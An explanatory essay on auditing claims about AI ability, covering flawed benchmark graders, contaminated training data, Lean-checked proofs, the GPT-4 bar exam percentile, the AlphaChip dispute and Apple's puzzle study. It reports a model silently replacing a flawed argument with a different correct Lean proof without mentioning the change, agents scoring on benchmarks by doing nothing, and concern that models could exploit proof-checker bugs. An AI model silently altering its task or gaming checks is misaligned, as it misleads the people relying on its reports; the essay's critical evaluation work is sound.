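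The damage from a bad grader depends on how good the model is. Suppose a model really solves a share s of the tasks, and the grader passes a share f of wrong work and fails a share r of right work. Then

reported score = s × (1 − r) + (1 − s) × f.

If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers (f) and rejects 15% of correct ones (r), a model that solves 20% of the tasks scores 21%, while one that solves 90% scores 77%. Accepting wrong answers mostly raises the scores of weak models, while strong models lose most from having correct answers rejected. A grading fault that hardly mattered when a benchmark was new can therefore distort its scores badly a few years later, as models improve.

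An evaluator can get a first estimate of f by submitting blank work. Estimating r is harder. The official solution will normally pass a test written around it, so the evaluator needs correct solutions that use a different method.

### A perfect score on questions nobody could answer

In June 2023, the preprint *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* presented 4,550 questions and solutions from the courses in MIT's mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science degrees. It reported that GPT-3.5 could solve a third of the curriculum and that GPT-4, with the right prompts, got a perfect score on a test set that excluded questions with images. The claim spread quickly on Twitter.

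Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, began to doubt the dataset within two hours of looking at the paper on 16 June. Some of the questions were incomplete and, Analytics India Magazine reported, impossible to answer. These questions alone discredit the grader, because a model can score 100% on a test that includes them only if the grader passes answers it shouldn't.

Some prompts also revealed the answers. The researchers had used few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the question, and had picked examples that resembled it. For some questions, the students found an identical or nearly identical example in the prompt. This contamination of the prompt would have inflated the score even if the model had never seen an MIT exam in training.

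The researchers had also used GPT-4 to mark the answers against the official solutions, and whenever it marked one wrong, they tried another style of prompt. This leaks information even if the grader never explains what was wrong. A student in an exam submits only one answer, but someone who flips a coin on a true-or-false question has a 97% chance of being right at least once in five attempts.

The students then reran the questions without examples and marked the answers by hand, with help from volunteers with doctoral-level expertise. Of the first 96 answers, covering about a third of the test set, roughly 58% were correct and 32% were wrong. The rest were each mostly correct or came from invalid questions. This was a preliminary count by people who already thought the paper was wrong, and with only 96 questions the 58% could easily be off by ten points. The students also used the simplest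 kind of prompt, so some of the gap between 58% and the paper's 100% may come from prompting that really helps. They had refuted the perfect score, but their figures suggest that GPT-4 could already answer about half of the questions correctly unaided.

On 24 June three of the paper's MIT co-authors, the professors Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, published a statement about it. The authors withdrew the preprint at about the same time. The reason they gave was that they didn't have permission to release the data, not that the grading was flawed.

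### Full marks for doing nothing

The same faults turn up in tests of agents, which are models that use tools over many steps to finish a task. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) proposed two conditions for trusting such a test. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

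The airline part of τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, includes some deliberately impossible tasks, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it. The agent is supposed to refuse these requests, but the benchmark also counted an empty reply as a success. So an agent that did nothing scored 38%, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

Not every score on the test was 38 points too high, because a competent agent also leaves the ticket alone and deserves the credit for it. But an agent that crashed gets the same credit as one that looked up the rules. Reporting scores for the possible and impossible tasks separately would fix much of this.

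KernelBench, which tests the ability to write fast programs for graphics chips, checked the programs on random inputs that could let incorrect ones pass. One of the functions the programs had to compute returns zero for every negative number, so a program that always outputs zero is correct on all negative inputs. Such weak testing overstated agents' ability to write correct programs by 31 percentage points. On SWE-Lancer, a test based on freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs.

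Other faults make agents look less capable than they are. In WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites, limits on how often agents could send requests stopped them from finishing some tasks.

An audit like this finds ways to cheat but gives little evidence of how often models used them. Someone has to read what an agent did on SWE-Lancer to learn whether its score is real. Repairs can still matter a lot, as when Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reduced the overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points.

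### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each taken from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix. It passes if its fix satisfies the tests that came with the original fix and doesn't break anything else. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems to remove unfair ones.

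The grader could be too lenient. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of the problems without a correct repair. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the grader could also be too strict. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and the company found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

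About 49 of the 138 problems had tests that were too narrow. In one, the tests import a function called *get_annotation*, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct repair fails if the programmer called the function something else. Another 26 had tests that were too wide. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a repair that dealt with three, and models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

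The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, where bad tests are likely to be more common. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If they could be solved only through luck or inside knowledge, a model without either would score at most about 84%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so there was little room left below that limit. The limit is rough because OpenAI calls the faulty problems "extremely difficult or impossible", and o3 may have solved some of them occasionally.

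The second reason was contaminated training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth about six points on the benchmark. The tests for one of them required an *edit_only* setting that the problem description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. The strict grader and the contaminated data therefore compounded each other, because a model that had seen the original repair could guess the names the tests required.

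To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one repair exactly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another repair word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash recalled one in detail when given little more than its identifying number. GPT-5 could see the official repairs and might have given hints, so a second model checked for leaks and people reviewed the strongest cases. The exercise shows that each model had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't measure how many points this added to their scores.

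The audit is more credible because OpenAI was criticising its own work. But OpenAI also had a motive to blame the test, because progress on it had slowed. The research group Epoch AI has also reviewed the benchmark, and now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

### Ten old proofs announced as new

Whether a mathematical proof is correct doesn't depend on who produced it, so a grader's opinion matters much less. But a claim about an AI system can still be wrong for other reasons.

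In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems, questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He soon deleted the post, as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*. The problems came from a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who said that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the answers.

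The solutions were correct, so checking every line of them wouldn't have exposed the mistake. Exposing it took someone who knew how the list was made. The AI had still shown a more modest but useful ability to search a scattered literature for results that the keeper of the list had missed.

AI systems were soon doing more than looking up old proofs. In January 2026, people working with them proved Erdős problems that really had been open, according to the timeline for Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. By August, OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and mathematicians were writing papers that built on the results.

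### 722 manuscripts and a sign error

OpenAI released a much larger set of mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the release covered 372 problems and was produced entirely by an internal model. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

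The next day the company withdrew three of the manuscripts. One had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on the same construction. Those three are 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but this figure is not the error rate, because it counts only errors found within a day. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI, who called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

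About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. Lean rejects a sign error of this kind because a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and stops at the first step that doesn't.

But the code has to state the right theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at this in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily have assumed that it did.

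### Checking the Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The 1859 hypothesis says that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, and it gives the best possible control over how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper.

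Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask of any such code. They were whether the formal statement means what people think it means, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not a similar one, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug in the checker. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had answered all four in the proof's favour.

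The statement was the easiest part. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added it, well before there was a proof it could have been written to fit. Dozens of people then compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was identical to Mathlib's version.

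The last question needed more care in 2026 than a few years earlier, because AI models had become very good at finding bugs. That summer they found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers, as Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*. Some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had never seen a model try this unless asked to. The communities therefore ran the proof through several checkers written independently in different programming languages. Two of these, including Breitner's, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

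Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, repeated the work from the published files. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results the theorems depend on and found no errors. Five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines that passed six checkers.

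Repeating a test is weak evidence when the test itself may be faulty, as with the harness that sent the model the correct answers. Here the repetition is convincing because the people who ran it changed the checker and the tool that compared the statements, which were the parts that could have been faulty. How hostile they were to Anthropic doesn't matter, because anyone who runs the same checker gets the same result. The company's interest in the outcome is therefore no reason to discount the result.

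An ordinary proof, unlike one checked in Lean, is only as reliable as the most careful reading it has had so far. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in it, which they had found with the help of AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

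### What the checker leaves open

People still have to check that a formal statement means what was intended. Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. People would notice that mistake quickly because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

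The risk grows with the number of definitions. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines that aren't in Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom could prove it. That's reasonable for this theorem because it gives a long, exact list, which a wrong definition would probably make false. But a proof wouldn't be reassuring if a wrong definition could make the statement trivially true.

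A correct Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a bad argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model supplied a correct proof instead, without mentioning the change. Someone who saw only that the code compiled would have thought the original argument was sound.

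They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result needs five and so proves slightly less. They accept that Lean establishes the theorem and don't say that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the paper still needs human referees.

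Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating faithfully from ordinary mathematical language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The proof concerns resolving every possible ambiguity. People can still compare one paper with its code, as the team did with some help from ChatGPT.

Lean cannot check whether a proof is new. It would have accepted all ten of the old Erdős solutions if someone had translated them into its language. This hardly matters for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have been looking for a proof for more than 160 years and would have noticed one. For an obscure problem on a list, someone has to search the literature before calling a solution new.

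The checker also can't show how much of the work people did, because the finished code would look the same either way. Torres summarises reporting that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, which is evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, which is closer to evidence of what a model can do alone. People also contributed indirectly, since the Riemann proof uses many published theorems and a library that mathematicians spent years building.

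To separate these contributions, an evaluator would need the prompts, the failed attempts and a record of who suggested each idea. OpenAI's October release helps by including figures on how many problems the model had tried and ten summaries of its reasoning. Because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is now public, future models may well have trained on it, which undermines the obvious test of giving the problem to a new model without an expert's help.

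## Correcting the comparison: the bar exam and chip design

A claim that an AI system outperforms people or older software depends on both the system's score and the score it is compared with. Checking the system's answers confirms only the first, so a sceptic can accept that score and still question the second. The people may have been unusually weak or badly prepared, like the untrained judges in the study of dating photographs. The older software may have had poor settings or less computing time.

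Sometimes public records already contain the right comparison. Otherwise someone has to produce it by running the rival software or recruiting people, as researchers do when they add a control group to a biology trial.

### One bar exam score, four percentiles

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test US law graduates take to become lawyers. OpenAI put the score "around the top 10% of test-takers", according to Tech Brew (2024). The score was 297 or 298 out of 400, depending on the account.

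Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of that percentile. OpenAI had explained how it worked out percentiles for other exams but not for this one. Katz and colleagues, who ran the simulation, mentioned in a footnote to *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) that the score approached the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent sitting. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The best match Martínez found was a February 2019 chart from Illinois, which still ran its own similar exam at the time. The chart puts 300 points at the 90th percentile.

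Most people who take the bar exam in February failed it in July. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat takers and 284 first-timers. The median February score on the state's 2019 chart was about 264, compared with 282 on a July chart. Martínez therefore compared the same GPT-4 scores with those of other groups.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
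| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. About 62% of first-time takers score below GPT-4, and about 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. Without the people who failed, the share below GPT-4 is

(0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.45.

Martínez's abstract says 48th, which in his own table is the percentile for a score of 300.

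He had no list of first-timers' scores, so he assumed a bell curve with an average of 287.6 and estimated its spread from New York's pass rate. The result doesn't depend much on that estimate. With any standard deviation from 30 to 40 points, GPT-4 ranks between the 60th and 64th percentiles among first-timers, and between the 41st and 49th among those who passed.

The 15th percentile for essays is less certain. Martínez calculated it by leaving out everyone who scored below 135 on the essays, as if they had all failed, but a good multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays. If scores on the two halves of the exam have a correlation of 0.7, GPT-4's essays would be nearer the 20th percentile under the same bell curves.

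According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez said at a New York State Bar Association course that the fairest comparison is with first-time takers, or with those who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with lawyers. That seems right, and the February group is probably not the best choice for any purpose. But even those who passed are an imperfect stand-in for good lawyers. Candidates usually gain nothing by scoring well above the pass mark, so many of them have little reason to try.

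Martínez also checked the score itself. Over his 50 runs of the multiple-choice section, GPT-4 averaged 75.6% correct, almost exactly the original 75.7%. He was less confident about the essay score. Before grading the exam, official graders train with a detailed marking guide and mark 30 practice essays blind until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues reported no such guide or training, and compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland whose marks were unknown. They didn't mark blind at first, though independent lawyers later gave blinded samples marks at least as high.

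If GPT-4's essays had scored nine points lower, they would have fallen from the 42nd percentile of first-timers to the 24th. GPT-4 would still have passed, since its total was 28 points above the usual pass mark. Its multiple-choice score also depended on the prompt. It was at the 64th percentile of first-timers with a bare instruction to answer the question, and at the 87th with worked examples.

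The correction reduces the size of the claim but still leaves a large improvement over GPT-3.5, which scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time test-takers. The 90th and 62nd percentile figures are both for a model from early 2023. Current models are far more capable, so neither figure measures how well AI would do on the exam now.

### A chip layout in six hours

The bar exam dispute was fairly easy to resolve because human candidates' scores were partly public. In a longer dispute over chip design, most of the original comparison took place inside Google.

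A block of a computer chip can contain hundreds of large components called macros, mostly memory, and millions of small logic cells. Engineers try to place the macros so that wires are short and signals arrive on time. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, trained a neural network to do this by reinforcement learning. It puts the macros on a grid one at a time, and a simpler program then places the logic cells in clusters. Only then does the network get its reward:

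reward = −wirelength − λ × congestion − γ × density.

Congestion measures how crowded the wires are, density measures how crowded the components are, and λ and γ are weights. The proxy cost is the reward with its sign reversed. It substitutes for the speed and power use of the finished design, which take much longer to work out.

The network first trained on up to 20 other blocks for 48 hours, a stage called pre-training, and then spent up to six hours on each new block. Google later named the method AlphaChip. The paper compared it with human engineers and with RePlAce, an academic program, on five blocks from Google's own AI chips (TPUs). It described the method's layouts as "superior or comparable" to the human ones on all key metrics.

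The paper's own results are a little more mixed than that. AlphaChip's most overdue signal was less late than the engineers' on all five blocks, but its total lateness across all late signals was worse on three of them.

The comparison of six hours with months of human work is also questionable. The months included revisions to the chip's design and waits of up to 72 hours for software to evaluate each layout. Human experts who later contributed layouts to a re-test spent less than 12 hours on each design.

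### The first re-test and Google's reply

In 2023, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, tested the code Google had released. The team compared it with RePlAce, human layouts, a commercial program from Cadence, and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random swaps and shifts to a layout. It keeps the changes that improve the layout and, early on, some that worsen it, so that it doesn't get stuck. The team concluded that annealing and human experts did better than Google's method. Kahng had a stake in the result because he was the senior author of RePlAce, which Google said its method had beaten.

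The re-testers also suspected that the method had a head start, because Google's procedure used a rough layout from a commercial design program to group the logic cells before the network began. On one design, wires were up to 10% shorter with the information from this layout than without it.

Igor Markov then combined the re-test with an unpublished Google study that had also favoured annealing, in a critique published in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024. He also alleged research misconduct. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) denied this and pointed out that Markov hadn't disclosed that he had co-authored the unpublished study or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. They also said *Nature* had investigated his concerns and found little to correct. The journal published an addendum and left the paper in place. According to Data Center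 Dynamics, Markov replied that "none of the major concerns" had been addressed. His critique contained no new experiments, so it added little to the evidence on which method was better.

Goldie and colleagues had more substantial objections to the re-test. Cheng and colleagues skipped pre-training, which Goldie and colleagues compared to judging a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. Cheng's team also used 26 processes to collect training experience instead of 512, and eight graphics processors instead of 16. They stopped some training runs too early, and tested on 45- and 12-nanometre designs, while Google's chips used manufacturing processes below seven nanometres.

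These were good reasons to discount the first re-test. A fair comparison should give the new method the preparation its inventors say it needs, just as it should give the older methods good settings.

### A second attempt with pre-training

*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025, repeats the comparison using a newer version of AlphaChip. Google had released this version pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, as Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* and its code release describe. Cheng and colleagues also added seven-nanometre designs, doubled the suggested training length and used 256 collection processes. They kept to eight graphics processors because Google researchers had recommended that set-up in an earlier paper.

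One of the re-testers' test designs was Ariane, a processor for which Google had published its own AlphaChip results. Their runs reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than Google's 0.787, so they are unlikely to have set up the method badly.

| Design | AlphaChip without pre-training | AlphaChip with pre-training | Annealing | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, Google's 7 nm version | 0.772 | 0.761 | 0.750 | 1.126 |
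| Four copies of Ariane, 7 nm | Training failed | 0.707 | 0.693 | 1.233 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 1.057 | 0.970 | 0.878 | 1.263 |
| MemPool, 45 nm | 1.280 | 1.108 | 1.175 | 1.715 |
| MemPool, 12 nm | 1.107 | 0.943 | 0.956 | 1.469 |

These are proxy costs, so lower is better. Google was right that pre-training matters. It made training possible on the enlarged Ariane design, and on both versions of MemPool, AlphaChip beat annealing only with pre-training. But annealing still had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine main combinations of design and manufacturing process. It also used much less computing. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, the pre-trained AlphaChip used about 24 times as much as annealing.

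However, proxy cost is a poor guide to the quality of the finished design. Human experts had the worst proxy costs in the table, but on BlackParrot the signals in their layout were late by a total of only 322 nanoseconds, compared with 1,487 for AlphaChip and 3,013 for annealing. When Cheng and colleagues compared 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design, all with fairly low proxy costs, they found almost no correlation between proxy cost and this measure of timing (0.09). Annealing's wins on proxy cost are therefore weak evidence that its chips would be better.

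AlphaChip and annealing were roughly level on final timing. The paper counts AlphaChip as the winner in six of nine comparisons, but the figures in its results table support five at most. Timing also varied a lot by chance. In nine runs on the same design, AlphaChip without pre-training gave totals from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Annealing had shorter wires in seven of the nine comparisons.

The comparisons with human experts and Cadence's commercial program are stronger evidence against AlphaChip. On the two larger designs, the experts did better on the final measures in five of six cases. Cadence's program had the shortest wires in eight of the nine main cases. Google had objected that commercial tools released after its paper might have borrowed from its work, so Cheng and colleagues tried the 2019 version of Cadence's program on one design. Its wires were still 13% shorter than the pre-trained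 AlphaChip's, though its timing was slightly worse. Cadence's program may have had an advantage, because Cheng and colleagues had used its macro layout when generating each design's logic cells.

The evidence did not support the sceptics' suspicion that the commercial program's rough layout gave AlphaChip a head start. In the new test, AlphaChip's wires were about 5% shorter without that layout than with it. Goldie and colleagues had also reported no loss of quality when they removed the layout on a TPU block.

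### What nobody outside Google can check

Google's best evidence is a blind test that it ran in May 2020. Engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced each one, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. It beat another on 15, lost on one and tied on four. Blinding is a strength, but Google chose the blocks, ran the rival programs and hasn't published the layouts. Goldie and colleagues say the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons.

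Google also reports that it used AlphaChip for 10 layouts in its TPU v5e chip, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. A company is unlikely to put bad layouts in such expensive chips to defend a research paper. Google's use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the layouts are useful, but it doesn't show that annealing or a newer commercial program would have done worse on the same blocks.

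Both sides' results could be correct, because a network pre-trained on TPU blocks may do better on the next TPU than on a university's test design. The Decoder reports that Google advises users to pre-train on their own blocks. Cheng and colleagues tried this, but mostly with flipped and shifted copies of the design they were testing, and got worse results than with Google's pre-trained version. Nobody outside Google can try it with a varied set of TPU blocks, because Google hasn't released them.

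Missing code and data have prolonged the dispute. The 2021 paper offered its code "upon reasonable request", according to Communications of the ACM. When Google released code in January 2022, two important parts came only as compiled programs that outsiders could run but not read. Researchers retesting the method had to reconstruct those parts, and Google then criticised the reconstruction as a possible source of errors. Cheng and colleagues say the full code and data were still unavailable in November 2025.

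Communications of the ACM reports that it later asked Google for results on public benchmarks and received none. Goldie and colleagues point to earlier results on Ariane and on designs from a 2015 contest. They also complain that the first re-testers ignored more than ten requests for the files needed to repeat the re-test's 45-nanometre results. The second re-test is much more open, and other researchers have repeated its annealing results.

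By 2026 the commercial stakes had grown. Ricursive, a company founded by the AlphaChip team, was valued at $4 billion, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026). Researchers working on newer versions of the approach have found fault with the original. *DiversePlace* (2026) describes AlphaChip and its early successors as slow, and *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises how much training experience AlphaChip needs.

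In *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*, naveenvenkat, one of the winners, describes a public 2026 contest that gave all entrants the same designs and a fixed running time. These shared conditions remove some arguments about unequal effort, but the contest ranked layouts by proxy cost, so it can't show which method makes the best chips.

The public evidence is now strong enough to reject a general claim that AlphaChip beats human experts and conventional software, but it can't settle whether AlphaChip beat them on the five TPU blocks in the 2021 paper. With the software vendors' permission, Google could let an outside team run the other methods on those blocks under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the final measurements.

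## Trying harder to get the ability out: claims that AI cannot do something

The first re-test of AlphaChip skipped the pre-training that its inventors recommended, which made the method look weaker than it was. Researchers who report that an AI system can't do something may underestimate it in the same way. Their result shows only that the system failed with the prompt, tools and computing budget they gave it. One success is enough to show that a system can do a task, if nobody leaked the answer and the grading is sound.

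Elicitation means choosing those things, and sometimes training a model further, to bring out what it can do. Too little elicitation (under-elicitation) makes a test understate the model's ability. People who re-test a negative claim hoping to refute it usually believe the model has the ability, and they may include companies that sell it. They can change several things, and each change can mislead in a different way.

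| What changes | Why the original test may have missed the ability | How the new test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | The model ran out of room before it finished | The extra computing may cost too much for real use |
| Tools | The model had to do by hand what a program does easily | The tool may do the part of the task that was in question |
| Answer format | The model knew the answer but couldn't give it in the required form | The new format may ask for something easier |
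| Number of attempts | An ability that works one time in five often fails in a single try | Extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer |
| Model | Newer models may have gained the ability | A newer model's success doesn't show that the old one could do it |

Sometimes a small change of wording brings out an ability that a model seems to lack. In 2023 a comparison of ChatGPT versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou raised the question of whether it was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence of lost capability. The model's responses to certain prompts had changed, and slightly different prompts brought the ability back.

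### Four puzzles and a collapse

Apple researchers made a much broader negative claim in June 2025 in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out long workings before answering. The researchers wanted problems they could make harder in small steps, and that models were less likely to have seen than popular benchmark questions.

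They chose four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two involved jumping checkers and stacks of blocks.

The models had to list every move. A program then simulated the moves, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Each model got 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, including their reasoning.

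Ordinary language models did at least as well as reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds of model scored almost zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them a step-by-step procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked "generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

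The paper got a lot of press coverage, and many people thought they knew what was wrong with it. The programmer Willison (2025), who had only skimmed it, thought the puzzles had become so long that the models ran out of tokens.

The most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), made the same objection, blaming the collapse on the design of the experiment. Alex Lawsen wrote it with Claude Opus, which he says did most of the writing. He later said that the reply was a joke and full of errors, according to The Decoder. A researcher then told him that reviewers regularly see conference submissions of about the same quality, as he recounts in a post quoted in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025). But some of the reply's objections were correct, so it's worth checking them one at a time.

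### How much the token limit explains

To move the largest disk in the Tower of Hanoi, the player first has to move all the others out of the way, and afterwards has to move them back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks need at least 2^N − 1 moves. Lawsen's corrected estimate is about ten tokens per move, which gives

tokens for one complete list ≈ 10 × (2^N − 1).

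| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Complete lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 206 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 50 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |

With 13 disks or more, no model could have finished within the token limit, however well it reasoned. Failures at those sizes were therefore not evidence of poor reasoning, and Apple's revised paper leaves out everything above 12 disks. Even 12 disks left little room, because the prompt told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they considered a solution. Writing that list once in the workings and once in the answer would take about 82,000 tokens.

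But the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, where a complete list takes up 2% to 4% of the token limit. Their first mistakes also came early, typically around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. The token limit therefore explains the failures from 13 disks up and perhaps some at 12, but not the collapse at eight.

The first version of Lawsen's reply put the limit much lower because it assumed that a model writes out the whole list again at every step. The total would then be about 5 × (2^N)² tokens, or roughly 81,000 for seven disks, which matches the point of collapse almost perfectly. Several readers pointed out that models don't work this way. Lawsen says a human reader of the draft had suggested the mistaken idea, though many people assumed Claude had made it up.

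The corrected reply concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. It argues that models stop because they expect the answer to be too long, and cites a re-run in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports quick experiments in which recent models underestimated their own capabilities, so a model that gives up might have succeeded if it had continued. But a model that stops early leaves a list that is correct as far as it goes, and Apple's program found mistakes within the lists. Counting unfinished lists separately from lists with mistakes would show how much of the collapse came from giving up.

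Small errors that build up over many moves could explain more of it. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles. An error rate of about 0.7% per move would produce that result if errors were independent.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out bad luck by making R1 choose its most probable next token every time, and it failed at eight disks. But without randomness, a model gives essentially the same answer each time, so this test amounts to a single attempt. R1 failed about four in five attempts anyway. Ten ordinary attempts, if independent, would have an 87% chance of including a correct solution, which a simple program could identify. Someone could therefore have used R1 to solve the puzzle even though its score had nearly collapsed.

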